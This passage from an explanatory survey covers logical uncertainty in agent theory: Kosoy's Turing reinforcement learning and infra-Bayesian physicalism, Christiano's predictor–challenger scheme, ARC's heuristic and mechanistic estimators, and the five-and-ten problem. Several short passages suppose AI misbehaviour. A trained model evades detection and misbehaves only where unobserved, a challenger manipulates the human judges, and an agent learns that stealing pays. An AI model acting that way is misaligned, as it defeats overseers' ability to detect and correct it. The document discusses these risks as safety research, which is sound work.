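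The agent can do better by using the computer while it waits. Let M be the claim that P1 and P2 always agree. M has to include the text of P2, so suppose the odds also start at 2^1000 to 1 against M, relative to the hypothesis that the two outputs are unrelated. The agent runs both programs on random numbers, and each match doubles the odds on M. About 1,010 comparisons at five minutes each take three and a half days, well within the time the agent spends learning H1. H1 and M together imply that P2 gives the winning button, so the agent can start earning a dollar a day after 110 days instead of 1,010.

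Kosoy generalised this into a requirement that separates mathematical samples, which are program runs, from physical samples, which are experiences of the outside world. For any purely mathematical hypothesis M and any physical hypothesis H, the agent should learn to exploit M and H together once it has enough mathematical samples for the complexity of M and enough physical samples for the complexity of H. Without the separation, an agent might need enough physical experience to cover the complexity of both.

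Running a program is an action that takes computing time, so the agent can choose to use that time on the questions that affect its reward, which a logical inductor can't do. Kosoy contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a hypothesis is either in the prior or not, and the agent can't decide while it operates which computations are worth running.

However, counting samples leaves out the work of finding P2. There are about 10^301 possible programs of 1,000 bits, and the agent can't compare each of them with P1. The example works if somebody suggests P2 or the agent has a good way of searching for it, but the requirement doesn't provide either. Kosoy described the proposal as half-baked and had not worked out the details.

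If the agent picked its test inputs by a fixed rule, P1 and P2 could agree on exactly those inputs and differ on the rest. Random sampling prevents this, as it does in the Miller-Rabin test. Kosoy later raised the same problem for learning mathematics in general, where a hypothesis leaves some things open and the agent has to prepare for the worst case.

### Whether a capable agent needs logic

Kosoy suggested Turing reinforcement learning during an online exchange with Abram Demski about whether sufficiently advanced agents use logic. She had argued that one could judge a hypothesis by its predictions of what the agent will perceive, without considering any logic inside the hypothesis. Demski replied that the same argument would rule out judging a hypothesis by its predictions, because the agent ultimately wants reward.

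An agent could try out strategies and keep those that earn the most reward, without predicting anything else. But rewards may be rare, while every observation tests a prediction, so learning to predict is useful practice for earning rewards even though it is a different task. Demski argued that logic helps with prediction in the same way. An agent can set itself any number of mathematical puzzles and check its answers, which may improve the reasoning it uses for everything else.

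Demski used chess as one example. A person who has just understood the rules can improve by thinking through possible games, so their progress should be limited by thinking time, not by the number of games they have played. He wanted a theory of how an agent can learn about a situation by reasoning before it observes one. An agent that had learned this way could have a reasonable chance of succeeding on its first real attempt.

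Kosoy's objection was mainly about method. She thought theory should start from what an agent achieves, such as a regret bound, and find out what kind of algorithm achieves it. This method justifies prediction. Regret bounds concern only reward, but the algorithms she used to prove them relied on posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The proof therefore shows why the agent needs hypotheses that make predictions. She knew of no comparable result for logic, though she said she would be very interested in being proved wrong.

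She also rejected the idea that "learning-theoretic agents" are a special kind of agent that can't get things right the first time. If learning theory proves that something is impossible, no agent can do it, whatever logic it uses. The chess player also needs some experience to learn the rules. Demski agreed, but pointed out that enough experience to learn the rules may be far too little to learn to play well.

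Kosoy tried to capture this within learning theory with the example of P1 and P2. H1 corresponds to the rules, which the agent learns from experience, and M to what it works out by itself. Demski accepted that her proposal captured some of his idea. He added that an agent could test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and so learn to judge harder programs that it can't run. Kosoy thought this had merit, but that researchers didn't need, and shouldn't use, formal logic to study it.

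They disagreed in a similar way about agents that, like FairBot, can read each other's source code. Kosoy saw little reason to model such agents as searching for proofs, and preferred to study a population of learners that meet in pairs, see each other's code and gradually learn to interpret it. She also described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programs run until a random stopping time and must always have an answer ready. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and copy the opponent's answers as they appear. If the run is likely to last long enough, neither player can gain by switching to another program, so two copies can sustain cooperation without proving anything.

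Demski suspected Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that keep it low, whereas he was looking for a notion of regret that captures what reasoners do. Kosoy replied that she did both. Logical induction had greatly improved Demski's understanding of how mathematicians make conjectures, even though its algorithm is hopelessly slow. Kosoy said it had also influenced her, by moving her away from strict Bayesianism and towards incomplete models, but she didn't think logic was the important part.

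Demski is right that people improve by thinking, and Kosoy's own example relies on this. Kosoy's demand for evidence is also fair. The agent in her example only compares the outputs of programs, so the example gives no reason to think that an agent needs sentences, axioms and rules of inference.

Kosoy had seen learning theory and the logical approach popular at MIRI as somewhat opposed, because learning theory emphasises finite, observable things and accounts for how much computation is needed, while the logical approach often starts from something no computer could run. She later noticed "very suggestive parallels" between them. The agent's beliefs about its computer are beliefs about mathematical facts. Incomplete hypotheses also resemble logical sentences, in that one can imply another and two can combine in ways that correspond to "and" and "or", although nothing corresponds to "not".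 She suggested that researchers might be able to use learning theory to find out which logic intelligent agents need, instead of guessing, and she expected it to be a logic of finite constructions.

### Physics and arithmetic in one hypothesis

In Turing reinforcement learning, the computer and everything else the agent learns about are outside the agent. Like Alexei, who has a controller and a screen, the agent still doesn't include its own thinking in the world it models. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes this boundary. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy described on the podcast AXRP (2022) as a way to analyse learning when one can't assume that the environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism develops incomplete hypotheses into a general theory. An ordinary Bayesian has one probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian has a set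 of them, gives none more weight than another, and chooses the action whose worst average result across the set is best.

One motivation was a flaw in agents like AIXI, which describe the world in terms of their own inputs. For such an agent, "when every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a simple hypothesis, because blackness is simple to describe in pixels. The hypothesis is very contrived when stated in terms of physics, because a camera is a complicated physical object. Kosoy and Appel write, "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics." They wanted an agent that starts with a description of the universe and locates itself by working out where the universe runs the agent's own program.

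The theory has four main objects:

- A computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, there are four computational universes, and three of them are mathematically false.
- A physical state is a description of the physical world, or of its whole history, in whatever terms the hypothesis uses.
- A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state, in the form of a set of probability distributions over pairs of the two.
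- The bridge transform takes a physicalist hypothesis and works out which facts about computations are present in the physical world.

The bridge transform represents those facts with the set of computational universes compatible with the physical state. If all of them give 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, the physical world contains that computation. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer. In that case, as Ogren (2025) points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, nobody could have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

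For example, suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and one physical object, a lamp. The agent has no idea which value the program returns, but it has the following beliefs about how the lamp depends on the program's output.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shared by both cases | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The last row shows the smaller number in each column. Whatever the output is, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. The lamp's behaviour therefore need not depend on the output with probability up to 0.3, but it does depend on it with the remaining probability of 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform gives exactly this result, so the universe fails to run the program with probability at most 0.3. The universe would certainly be running the program if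 the lamp were always off for 0 and always on for 1, but it might not be running it at all if the two rows were identical.

The theory doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half and thinks there is a 10% chance that the universe doesn't run the program. In that 10%, nothing physical depends on the output, so the bridge transform requires the hypothesis to allow an output of 1 throughout. Together with the 45% in which the program runs and returns 1, this makes 55%, but the hypothesis allows only 50%. The contradiction disappears only if the agent is certain that the universe runs the program. In a discussion of the theory, Kosoy explained that an agent with ordinary probabilities has to conclude that more or less every program is always running.

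This has a strange consequence for bets on the googolth digit of pi, where one ticket pays a dollar if the digit is odd and another pays a dollar if it is even. An agent with no idea about the digit prepares for the worst, so it won't pay anything for either ticket alone, although it would pay up to a dollar for both. If it learns enough to value each ticket at exactly fifty cents, it must also believe that something in the universe computes the digit. A person who accepts the bet at fifty cents usually doesn't believe this. A logical inductor's price for a share doesn't imply it either, so the two theories can disagree even about a single digit.

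Putting the agent inside the universe lets the environmental treatment include the reasoner's own calculations. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent that learns a mathematical fact is part of the physical world, so the world then contains that fact too. They suggest that this may help make it objective which computations the universe runs, but they leave the question open.

They also check that Turing reinforcement learning is a special case of the new theory. If there is a clear boundary between agent and environment, and the agent has access to a computer whose programs are unrelated to the agent, the new theory evaluates the agent's strategies exactly as the old one did. A physicalist agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation, whereas the older theory treats the simulation as just another output.

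### Progress since 2021

In the original theory, the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal another computation. Kosoy and Appel showed that, as a result, an agent's goals may as well satisfy what they call the monotonicity principle, which says that running more computations never makes things worse. For example, if an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, then seeing both must be at least as good as seeing either, and seeing neither must be the worst outcome. The principle also implies that even a world full of suffering can't be worse than nothing. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

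Ogren removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. His version keeps only the descriptions in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows, then adds back what the theory's other requirements demand. In the lamp example, the original transform allows the probability that the program isn't running to be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, while Ogren's version keeps the case where it is 0.3. An agent can then prefer a world in which fewer computations run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed description of the same world would no longer always sharpen the agent's conclusions about which programs are running.

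Most of the other recent progress concerns incomplete hypotheses in general. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a slot machine problem in which the agent's hypotheses only partly specify how each machine behaves, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this work, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation such problems take. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard learners in the worst case. These results give the general theory the kind of guarantee Kosoy had asked for, but they don't test her ideas about mathematics, because a slot machine problem doesn't include an attached computer. Physicalism had no regret bounds in 2021, and *Interpreting Quantum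 Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which extends it to quantum theory, still calls the framework "somewhat tentative".

Kosoy has also sketched what learning would mean for a physicalist agent. In her sketch, mathematics is easier to learn than physics because the physical world contains traps, which are actions that do permanent harm. An agent cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error if the first error is fatal. Running a program is safe if its side effects can be ignored, so the agent can experiment freely. She therefore splits the agent into three parts. A simulator runs thought experiments, a learner chooses them and studies the results, and a controller interacts with the outside world using a program the learner wrote. The agent keeps a fixed prior about physics and learns the mathematics it needs to plan well under that prior.

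A full account of logical uncertainty is still a goal of this research. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding page for Kosoy's research group, lists "metacognitive agents" as one of three main areas of work. Kosoy describes them as an extension of reinforcement learning theory that can explain logical uncertainty, symbolic reasoning and how agents deal with traps.

### Claims that no run can settle

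A computer can settle any question about what a program returns by running it, if the program finishes. Many mathematical claims can't be settled this way. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks even numbers one by one could refute it by finding an exception, but could never confirm it. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and no finite list of primes could confirm or refute it. A logical inductor assigns a probability to both conjectures, but an agent in Turing reinforcement learning has beliefs only about related finite questions, such as whether a search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture will find one within a trillion steps.

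Kosoy regards this as a strength because she considers it a philosophical error to build a theory of agents on infinite and unobservable objects. Her definition of learning deliberately requires nothing about programs that never finish. A hypothesis that such a program will finish by a given time is false, and if the hypothesis gives no time limit, the agent can never know that it has waited long enough, so no amount of computing is enough to learn it. Physicalism has the same difficulty, since a computational universe is supposed to assign an output to every program and some programs have none. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this in a footnote but say it turns out not to matter much. Ogren avoids the problem by considering only a finite set of computational universes.

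Every theory that a computer can run has to omit something, as Demski and Garrabrant note about beliefs in logic generally. The omission in this one matters if an agent would need the omitted part. An engineer may want to know that a control program will never issue a dangerous command, which is a claim about infinitely many steps. In practice, a guarantee for the next hundred years would be enough. That claim is finite, but checking it by running the program could take a hundred years, and there may be too many possible inputs to try.

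A proof could settle the matter sooner, and the agent can use its computer to search for proofs and check them. It can observe that whenever the proof checker accepts a claim about a short run, the claim turns out to be true, and then rely on the checker for longer runs. Demski makes much the same suggestion, that an agent should test its ways of reasoning on cases it can run. But unless the agent's prior already includes some logic, its only reason to trust a proof about a run it can't complete is that such proofs have been right before.

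The prime numbers show that a pattern can hold in every run a computer has made and still be provably false. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates the number of primes up to n for every sizeable n that anyone has checked directly. An agent that learned only from runs would become almost certain that it always does. But in 1914 the mathematician John Littlewood proved that the formula underestimates the number infinitely often, and later work showed that this first happens below about 1.4 × 10^316. No computer will ever reach the first such case by counting primes. Kosoy could fairly reply that the mistake would never reduce the agent's reward, which is probably true for this formula, but a mathematician who wanted to know whether the pattern always holds would still have the wrong answer.

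## Training a predictor on mathematical statements

Kosoy's agent would trust a proof about a run it can't finish only because similar proofs have been right before. Machine learning offers a way to build a whole system on that kind of evidence. Researchers would collect statements whose truth is already known, label each one true or false, and train a model to predict the labels. They would then use it to predict the labels of statements nobody has settled. In this proposal, "true" is a label on a sentence much as "cat" is a label on a photograph, and the unknown logical fact is a hidden feature of the world.

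Paul Christiano set out the main objection in *Learning and logic*, an essay on Arbital. Labels exist only for statements that are easy enough to check, so the model gets no training on harder ones, and nobody can measure how well it does on them. Holding back some labelled statements as a test doesn't help, because those are easy too.

Christiano thinks a model trained on a simple function such as multiplication might well generalise from easy cases to hard ones. But judging arbitrary sentences draws on many more abilities, and he would not be surprised if models that did well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on very hard ones. Littlewood's result about primes shows the danger, because a model trained on every case that anyone has checked directly would learn a false rule.

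Labeling the hard statements with experts' best guesses instead would train the model to predict those guesses. If the experts shared a mistake, the model would score best by repeating it.

This matters for alignment because people will want AI systems to answer questions whose answers people can't verify. Christiano gives the example of finding the mass of the Higgs boson with no external check on the result. Logic is convenient for studying this problem because its questions have exact meanings, and the only thing missing is a way to check the answers.

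In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano described a similar gap in the training of current systems. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they detect, but this may produce a model that tries harder to avoid penalties. Such a model could look the same as a well-behaved one throughout training and misbehave only where nobody can catch it. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

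### What a proof checker can label

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so people can label some statements they could never have settled themselves. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can verify every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had trained by trying to prove or disprove a huge collection of formal statements, and Lean's checks supplied the labels.

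That result is already old for the field. By August 2026, Christiano could assume that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves simple, randomly generated maths problems at a high rate. If a system can also write a proof in Lean, which a machine can check, its user has a reason to accept the answer without trusting the system.

Better provers therefore let the checker label more statements, but no prover can let it label all of them. The checker labels a statement only after something has found a proof or a disproof, and some statements have neither. Even when one exists, no program can always tell in advance whether it is a proof or a disproof, or Judge would be possible after all.

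The labeled statements are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a prover settles 600 of 1,000 statements, and a separate model that hasn't seen the proofs predicts 590 of those 600 correctly. The prover couldn't settle the other 400, so the model's 98% success rate may be a poor guide to its accuracy on them. Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures what the user wanted to know, and nobody has a formal version of "this plan is safe".

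### Hard questions that come with answers

A questioner can sometimes label a hard question by producing the answer first. For example, someone who multiplies two random 300-digit primes can ask whether the second-last digit of the smaller prime is odd. The questioner knows the answer, but as far as mathematicians know, anyone who sees only the product would need an impractically long calculation to be sure of it.

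Questions of this kind are important in the theory that Kosoy (2016) developed in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, before her work on Turing reinforcement learning. She begins with a car's licence plate, 7614829. A friend bets at ten to one that the number is composite. By the prime number theorem, about 6% of numbers of this size are prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies it by 3/2 and 5/4. This gives about 22% (nearer 24% without the rounding), so the bet is worth taking, although it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

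Kosoy judges such a probability by how well the method that produced it performs across a distribution of questions. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if not. The error of an estimator P is the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over that distribution. If 22% of the numbers that pass these simple tests are prime, always answering 0.22 gives an error of about 0.17, compared with 0.22 for always answering 0 and 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

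An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an efficient program whose average error no other efficient program can beat by more than a negligible amount as the questions get harder. Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, these estimates behave like probabilities. They are calibrated, and the estimate that one of two incompatible answers holds is the sum of their separate estimates. If knowing one answer doesn't help an efficient program estimate another, the estimate that both hold is the product of their separate estimates, as with independent events. When efficient programs can't rule out a supposition, the probability of an answer given that supposition can be well defined even if the supposition is false.

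Kosoy shows how to build an estimator that is optimal in a slightly weaker sense when a program can generate questions with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates a sample of labelled questions, runs every program up to a certain length on them for a limited time, and keeps the program with the smallest squared error. This adds a guarantee to the labelled-data proposal, because the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions the estimator will be given.

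Christiano's hard sentences have no such generator, because nobody knows how to produce random conjectures as deep as Goldbach's along with their answers. Kosoy avoids committing her theory to sentences like "there are no odd perfect numbers", since a bet on one might never be settled. The theory is also of little use for a single digit of pi, because if the distribution contains only one question, the best program is the one that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is.

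### A predictor and a challenger

*Learning and logic* sketches another way to train a model on sentences without labels, which is to penalise it for assigning inconsistent probabilities. A predictor P assigns a probability to any sentence. A challenger A, trained by reinforcement learning, picks a group of related sentences, and P assigns a probability to each one separately. If these probabilities are inconsistent, A receives a reward and P receives a penalty that depends on how far its probabilities are from the nearest consistent set. The sentences contain no "for every" or "there exists", but a sentence with a variable counts as a claim about every value of that variable.

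Christiano allows four kinds of challenge.

| Challenge | What P's answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Splitting | P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) |
| Special case | If φ has a variable, adding one instance of φ to it leaves its probability unchanged |
| Equivalence | Two obviously equivalent sentences get the same probability |
| Observation | A sentence that the system has observed to be true gets probability 1 |

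If A used only observations, the game would reduce to ordinary training on labelled statements. With the other challenges, A can take P through an unlabelled computation one step at a time and so force P to be right about it.

For example, suppose a program stores a single bit, which starts at 1 and flips at every step. Let B(t) mean that the bit is 1 after t steps. The observed facts are B(0) and the rule "B(t+1) is true exactly when B(t) is false". P gives B(3) a probability of 0.7, although the bit is actually 0 by then. A can correct this as follows:

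1. Observation challenges force P to give both B(0) and the rule probability 1.
2. A special-case challenge sets t to 0, which gives "B(1) is true exactly when B(0) is false". Splitting challenges then force P to give this instance probability 1, both alone and together with B(0).
3. Those two sentences together are obviously equivalent to the same two sentences with "not B(1)" added. So "not B(1)" must also have probability 1, and B(1) must have probability 0.
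4. A repeats the process for t = 1 and t = 2, which forces the probability of B(3) down to 0.

A run of a billion steps would need about a billion repetitions. Ideally, P would learn shortcuts from the shorter runs, such as "the bit is 0 after an odd number of steps". A would then need to check only some of the steps.

A can enforce proof by induction without a special rule for it. Suppose P assigns high probability to a property holding for 0, and to the claim that whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1, but low probability to it holding for 1,000,000. A can query P about 500,000, then keep querying the midpoint of whichever half contains the fall in probability. After about 20 queries, A reaches two neighbouring numbers where P's probabilities conflict with the claim about n and n + 1. If P spreads the fall over all million steps, each conflict will be tiny, but Christiano thinks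 a more sophisticated challenger could limit this problem.

P can never win the game outright. Christiano points out that only a coherent distribution would pass every possible challenge. No program can compute one once the observations include enough arithmetic, so A can always find another inconsistency, however many training repairs. At best, P becomes consistent on the kinds of questions A tends to generate.

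### Which inconsistencies matter

This makes A's choice of questions crucial, but nothing in the rules directs A towards useful ones. An engineer may care about a single sentence, such as "this control program won't open the valve in its first trillion steps", but A gets the same reward for finding an error in P's prediction about an unrelated formula. Christiano calls this the scheme's most important deficiency and writes that "without correcting it, the whole thing is useless".

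Christiano considers a few remedies. One is to multiply A's reward by P's estimate of how strongly the challenged sentence is correlated with the sentence the engineer cares about. But A would then get no reward for a connection that P has missed, which may be exactly the one P needs to learn. Another is to train a separate function to score relevance, starting from the engineer's sentence and giving high scores to sentences related to it. A could also concentrate on short sentences, but P would then have to detect every argument made of short sentences, relevant or not. He doesn't claim a principled justification for any of these.

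The referee also accepts only logical inconsistencies. P could give 20% to "this digit is a 7" for every distant digit of pi and split the other 80% among the other nine digits. A might have learned that 10% works better, but it would have no quick way to prove P inconsistent. The traders in logical induction can profit from this mistake as the digits become known. Christiano considers training a referee on human judgements. Such a referee could recognise more kinds of error, but a capable challenger would then have a reason to manipulate the people making the judgements.

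### Estimates that arguments can revise

Mathematicians often make good estimates without labels or proofs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ask whether a program could do the same.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" defines a heuristic estimator as an algorithm that takes a statement or quantity, together with a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. It always gives an answer, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a proof. Anyone can add an argument, which may change the guess. The estimator's main rule is the presumption of independence: if nobody has pointed out a connection between A and B, it takes the probability of both to be P(A) × P(B).

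The leading example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, each with probability about 1/ln x, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a billion gives a prediction of about 2.59 million pairs.

However, the two events are connected. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Both numbers avoid it only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation gives factors of 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7.

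| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin prime pairs below a billion |
|---|---|
| None | 2.59 million |
| Divisibility by 2 | 5.19 million |
| 2 and 3 | 3.89 million |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 3.65 million |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 3.55 million |
| All primes | 3.425 million |

The actual number is 3,424,506. The corrections raise the first estimate by about 32%, and the final estimate is off by less than 0.1%, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. The second row is further from the truth than the first, even though its argument is valid. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed. But once the estimator has the full argument for a well-supported estimate, they want it to stay near that estimate whatever misleading arguments follow. Demski's trolls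 could manipulate a reasoner that conditions on theorems because it lacked this protection.

A new argument can also overturn an estimate completely. The presumption of independence predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, as it does for pairs that differ by 2. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. A heuristic estimator's probability therefore accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility that someone has missed an argument. A logical inductor would not automatically respond to the twin prime argument, though Christiano and colleagues expect that it would learn to rely on such arguments after they had predicted well.

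They also want estimates to add up correctly, agree with proofs and be unaffected by irrelevant or repeated arguments. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the properties on their list, and their own best attempt often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some kind were usually too low, it should already have raised them. ARC's summary of that work rejects one formal version of this requirement, called accuracy, and leaves open which version is right.

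### Reading a network instead of testing it

ARC has since concentrated on a more specific goal, which it explains in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Engineers normally estimate how often a neural network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. ARC wants an estimator that is at least as accurate for the same computing time but works "mechanistically", by deduction from the network's structure. The estimator may use an explanation of that structure that is about as long as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people.

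ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. A model that learns from labelled statements depends on that assumption. An overview by one of ARC's researchers illustrates the rule with a function that is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. The goal is to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Suppose 1,000 random values add up to −32. Sampling gives −32/1,000, or −0.032. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of zero and presumes independence treats the unseen values as balanced, so it gives −32/2^30, or practically zero. If the values did lean one way, the estimator would need an argument for why.

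The same overview treats logical and empirical uncertainty alike. A smart gambler with limited computing power might give a party a 52% chance of winning an election and the trillionth digit of pi a 50% chance of being even, and treat the two as uncorrelated. Under ARC's rule, the gambler still updates the two estimates differently, because seeing other digits of pi doesn't change the estimate for this one without an argument that connects them.

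ARC has met its goal for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that estimates the average output of a layered network with random weights without running any inputs through it. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and works out an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, tracking averages, correlations and, for more accuracy, more complicated relationships. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, it needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

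The results on rare events matter more for safety. With N samples, an engineer learns almost nothing about an event whose probability is far below 1/N. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new algorithm, using about as much arithmetic as running N samples, sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. If this worked on advanced AI systems, developers could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting to see it happen.

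However, the method depends on the weights being random, and training introduces structure that the algorithm doesn't track. ARC hopes to supply that structure as advice, updated after each training step, but doesn't yet know how to produce the advice. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls it very likely that explanations of trained networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

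## The agent's own action as an unknown logical fact

An embedded agent can't predict its own action from the outside, as an engineer does when reading a network's weights to estimate what it will do. The agent's choice is the output of its own program, so if it knows its source code, "I will take the path on the left" is a logical fact in the same way as "this digit of pi is odd". The agent doesn't know this fact yet because it hasn't finished deciding.

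The agent's own reasoning determines its action, but not the digit. To choose well, the agent also needs to know what would follow from each possible action, including those its program will never output. Someone betting on a digit doesn't have to choose the digit by comparing what would happen if it were odd with what would happen if it were even.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong when an agent that cares only about money faces an easy choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

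An agent usually chooses by comparing the expected payoff given each action. But if it has already worked out that it will take the $10, conditioning on taking the $5 gives 0/0, just as conditioning on the wrong parity of a digit did. A logically omniscient agent that knows its code always has this problem, because its action follows from the code. A more limited agent may have it too, since it can also work out what it is about to do.

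The agent could search for proofs instead. Let A be the agent's program and U the program for its universe. Each can refer to the other's text, much as Contrary could refer to its own. U outputs 10 if A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5. A does the following:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
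2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, A always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find no reason to take it and A to output 10 by default.

This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. The same theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor's proofs.

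Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", and "not P" is added to its axioms. The larger theory proves that arithmetic alone cannot prove P. This amounts to proving the larger theory's consistency, because deriving a contradiction from "not P" would prove P. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory is therefore inconsistent. So "not P" leads to a contradiction, and arithmetic proves P.

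Now let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". The second half looks false, but arithmetic can prove the whole sentence:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then A's search finds a proof of P, unless it finds another proof with x greater than y first. Either way, A outputs 5.
2. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A doesn't output 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" part, which makes it true as well.
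4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
5. Arithmetic can prove steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
6. A's search finds a proof, and A takes the $5.

None of these steps is a mistake. "If A takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in classical logic because A doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual makes an action look bad, so the agent avoids it and never finds out otherwise. Searching for longer doesn't help A, because A takes the $5 only if its search is long enough.

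### Making the agent less sure of itself

A needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both actions pay, then takes the action that pays more. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. In this simple universe, the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short, so an agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. So if someone replaces U with a complicated program that behaves identically, the shortest proof is a spurious one.

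People often reply that a real agent can never be certain of its action, because its hardware might fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, so going right looks terrible whatever is on that path. If this is the agent's only reason for going left, it hasn't compared the paths. Being unsure which problem it faces doesn't help the agent either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the spurious argument conditional on facing it.

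The chicken rule is a more direct repair. If the agent ever proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action immediately. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent can never prove in advance what it will do. Under this rule, A can no longer complete step 3, because it can't rule out taking the $10. It would take the $10 if it proved that it wouldn't, and it can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving that arithmetic is consistent. Even in that case U would pay $10, so A can't conclude that the $10 bill is worth nothing.

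An agent that learns from experience can use epsilon-exploration, which means taking every action with at least a small probability. If it plays many similar games, it should learn that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

But exploration shows only what happens when an action is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a security guard job. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who won't steal. A rare, random theft may go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a one-off anomaly is worth punishing. If the agent learns from this that stealing works well and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see the policy in the code and turn the agent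 down.

Humans have no trouble with this choice. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find the idea of taking the $5 absurd, but they still see that it would be worse. Demski and Garrabrant find the example worrying because nobody can yet state formally what people do when they choose correctly, even for an agent that knows everything about its world. They don't expect intelligent machines to fail at such a simple choice.

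### A variable for the decision itself

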